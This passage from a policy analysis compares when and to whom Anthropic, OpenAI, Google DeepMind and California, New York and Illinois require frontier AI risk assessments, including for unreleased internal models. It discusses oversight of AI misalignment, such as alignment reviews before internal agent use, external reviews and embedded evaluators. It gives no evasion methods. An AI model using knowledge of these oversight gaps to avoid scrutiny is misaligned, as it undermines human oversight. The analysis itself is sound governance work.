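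The drawback is that a report can omit an important model on the day it is published. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, so it didn't have to cover that model in a report published three weeks later. If the next Risk Report appears on the last permitted day, the information that the previous one had to include will be 214 days old. At the growth rates calculated earlier, the time horizon of the best models would have increased by a factor of about 3.4 to 5.3 in that time.

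In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters. The event triggers depend on what a model can or might do, so a lapse in safeguards wouldn't necessarily have set one off. The policy leaves such lapses mainly to the next Risk Report, which is a good argument for keeping a calendar deadline.

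thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of the exercise and changed his mind because the company had revealed so much that it didn't have to. But the document was 186 pages long, and few outsiders will read that much several times a year.

### What Anthropic reports about unreleased models

The August report assessed an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. The company used it heavily for coding and other work, and found it noticeably better than earlier models at many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it regularly trains and doesn't intend to release. The Code requires no Model Report for such a model, so in this voluntary report Anthropic told the public more than it necessarily had to tell the AI Office.

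The 30-day rule for internal models can also require reporting sooner than the Code does. Company C, which found its unreleased model's hacking skill in June but had no Model Report due until December, might have had to publish an analysis in July under Anthropic's policy. However, the rule covers only misalignment and automated research, so Company C would have to judge whether the hacking skill made either significantly more dangerous. If it was worried only about criminals using the skill, the rule wouldn't apply.

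The 30 days also begin with the company's own determination, so a slow decision postpones the deadline. This kind of deadline has already led to a dispute. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post about version 3.0, argues that Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview may have required a published discussion within 30 days. It adds that giving the model to a small group of customers might have counted as a public release, which would have made the discussion due at once. Anthropic did publish a risk analysis in April, which described Mythos Preview as its most capable model and as already in heavy internal use. The dispute is partly about what counts as deployment, a question a supervisor would also face. In May, Anthropic revised its rules for these additional analyses.

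According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before giving it broader tasks as an agent inside the company. A day is short, but the review comes at the right moment, just before staff start relying on the model. Outsiders see the result only if Anthropic later publishes it.

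### Who checks a Risk Report

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. They send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. At least 200 employees get the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to send the report to any government.

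Anthropic must get an external review of a report if the report is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic must then give reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and ask the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days.

A trial review of the first report took longer to appear. METR (2026) published it on 8 May, 73 days after Anthropic announced the report. The review covered the section on automated research, which argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or less capable Anthropic models was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had announced the more capable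 Mythos Preview. A review published after a report can improve the next report, but it comes too late to influence how the company first uses the model under review.

Anthropic can also change its own timetable. It issued five versions of the policy, from 3.0 to 3.4, in 134 days, and the last two changed rules on timing or coverage. The board must approve changes in consultation with the trust, and the company publishes a log of them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. About once a year, an outside firm is to review whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

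### OpenAI's tests and announcements

OpenAI also tied evaluations to effective compute at first. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled, among other occasions. That threshold is stricter than Anthropic's fourfold increase. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it doubles about every 3.8 months.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties assessment to the model and its planned use. It covers frontier models intended for release, as well as agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial step up in capability. OpenAI first runs automated tests that are easy to repeat. If a result passes a warning level, specialists can investigate in more depth. An internal advisory group then reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders. A model at the High level needs adequate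 safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

OpenAI can delay a release assessment by delaying the release, which does little harm if nobody is using the model. Internal agents are a harder case because OpenAI itself decides whether one is a substantial step up. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so some of these details may change.

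OpenAI published its August warning about Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after it reached its conclusion. That was 27 days before the model's rollout began, when the Code would normally have required a Model Report. The warning was much shorter than a Model Report, but it shows that a developer can publish one within a day of reaching a conclusion. The early warning depended on the company's goodwill, and nobody outside could have known if it had waited.

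OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators, on 28 May to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU Code. It has sections on reporting about models, reporting incidents and assessing the framework itself. The company still bases its own decisions, including practices that go beyond the law, on its Preparedness Framework.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

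Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of re-evaluating models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions replaced these numbers with a commitment to test the most powerful models regularly. The tests are meant to give warning before a model reaches a "critical capability level", the point at which it could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Each test has an alert threshold, set low enough that the model shouldn't reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

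This makes the test interval and the alert threshold depend on each other. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once its time horizon on hacking tasks reaches 40 hours, and horizons double every 89 days. With tests every three months, the alert threshold has to be about 20 hours. With tests every six months, it has to be about ten hours, because the horizon could quadruple between tests. A company that wants to test less often should therefore set a lower threshold. The calculation fails if a capability appears suddenly, so the threshold also needs a safety margin.

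When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind reviews the safety case, its argument that the safeguards are adequate. Since September 2025, this review can also apply to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. The company mostly keeps the result internal, but it aims to inform the appropriate authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

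### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must review their safety framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model.

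California law requires a large AI developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The developer must send the summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports to the office in writing.

If company C were subject to this rule and had sent its last summary on 1 May, the next would be due on 1 August, 47 days after the June finding. The Model Report under the Code would follow 122 days after that summary. But the developer could choose a longer schedule, and the usefulness of a summary of "any assessment" depends on the assessment. A company that had not yet examined the new skill would have little to send. The quarterly summary still resembles the insurers' quarterly figures more closely than anything in the Code does, because an authority receives it whether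 or not the company is about to release something.

Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. A developer has 15 days after discovering one to report it to the state of California, or 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* finds the California law and the EU rules similar in nature, but the Code is much more detailed.

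New York's RAISE Act, which builds on California's approach, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The act also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's insurers. The office's staff could therefore learn from colleagues who already know how companies report on their own risks.

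Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor reviewing the past year could discover that a company had ignored a trigger or taken months to reach an obvious conclusion, which makes the event triggers harder to evade. But the discovery could come long after the danger, and an annual audit would be a poor way to find a new capability.

The table compares the main rules by the same four questions.

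| Rule | What starts the assessment or report? | Can the company postpone it? | Unreleased models? | Who receives the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Three to six months since the last one | Within that range, or by changing its policy | Yes, if they add significant risks of certain kinds | Board, trust and staff; redacted version for the public |
| Anthropic's additional analysis | A much more capable release, or a finding about an internal model | By taking longer to reach the finding | Yes, for misalignment and automated research | The public |
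| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A planned release or a substantial step up in an internal agent | By delaying the release or disputing the step | Yes, for some agents | Company leaders; the public at major releases |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Regular tests and alert thresholds | By spacing the tests further apart | Yes | Mostly the company; authorities in some cases |
| California's transparency report | Release or substantial modification | Only by delaying the release | No | The public |
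| California's internal-use summary | Normally three months since the last one | By setting another reasonable schedule | Yes | Office of Emergency Services |

### Evaluators who work inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, coordinate their pace and work towards global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

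An embedded evaluator could watch training runs, read test results as they come in and ask why staff had postponed an assessment. At company C, the evaluator might learn about the hacking skill within days of the June finding. The report's date would matter less, because the evaluator wouldn't have to wait for the company to decide the finding was significant. Access to unreleased models is the evaluator's main advantage over a reviewer who receives a finished report.

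Since the promises were made, METR has published its October assessment of Anthropic, which relies partly on non-public evidence. It is unclear whether the assessment was part of the new commitment.

The arrangement is also voluntary, so a company could limit which meetings or systems an evaluator can access, or end the access after a disagreement. Evaluators may also become reluctant to criticise a company they work beside every day, especially if it pays them. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports offer a partial remedy. They exclude people with a financial interest in the company and organisations that depend entirely on business from it or similar companies, and they let reviewers publish their concerns, apart from confidential information.

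That last exception could matter a lot to an embedded evaluator. Details of an unreleased model are likely to be confidential, so an evaluator who found a dangerous capability in June might be unable to tell the AI Office before December. The agreement would have to name the authorities the evaluator may warn and let the evaluator warn them without the company's consent.
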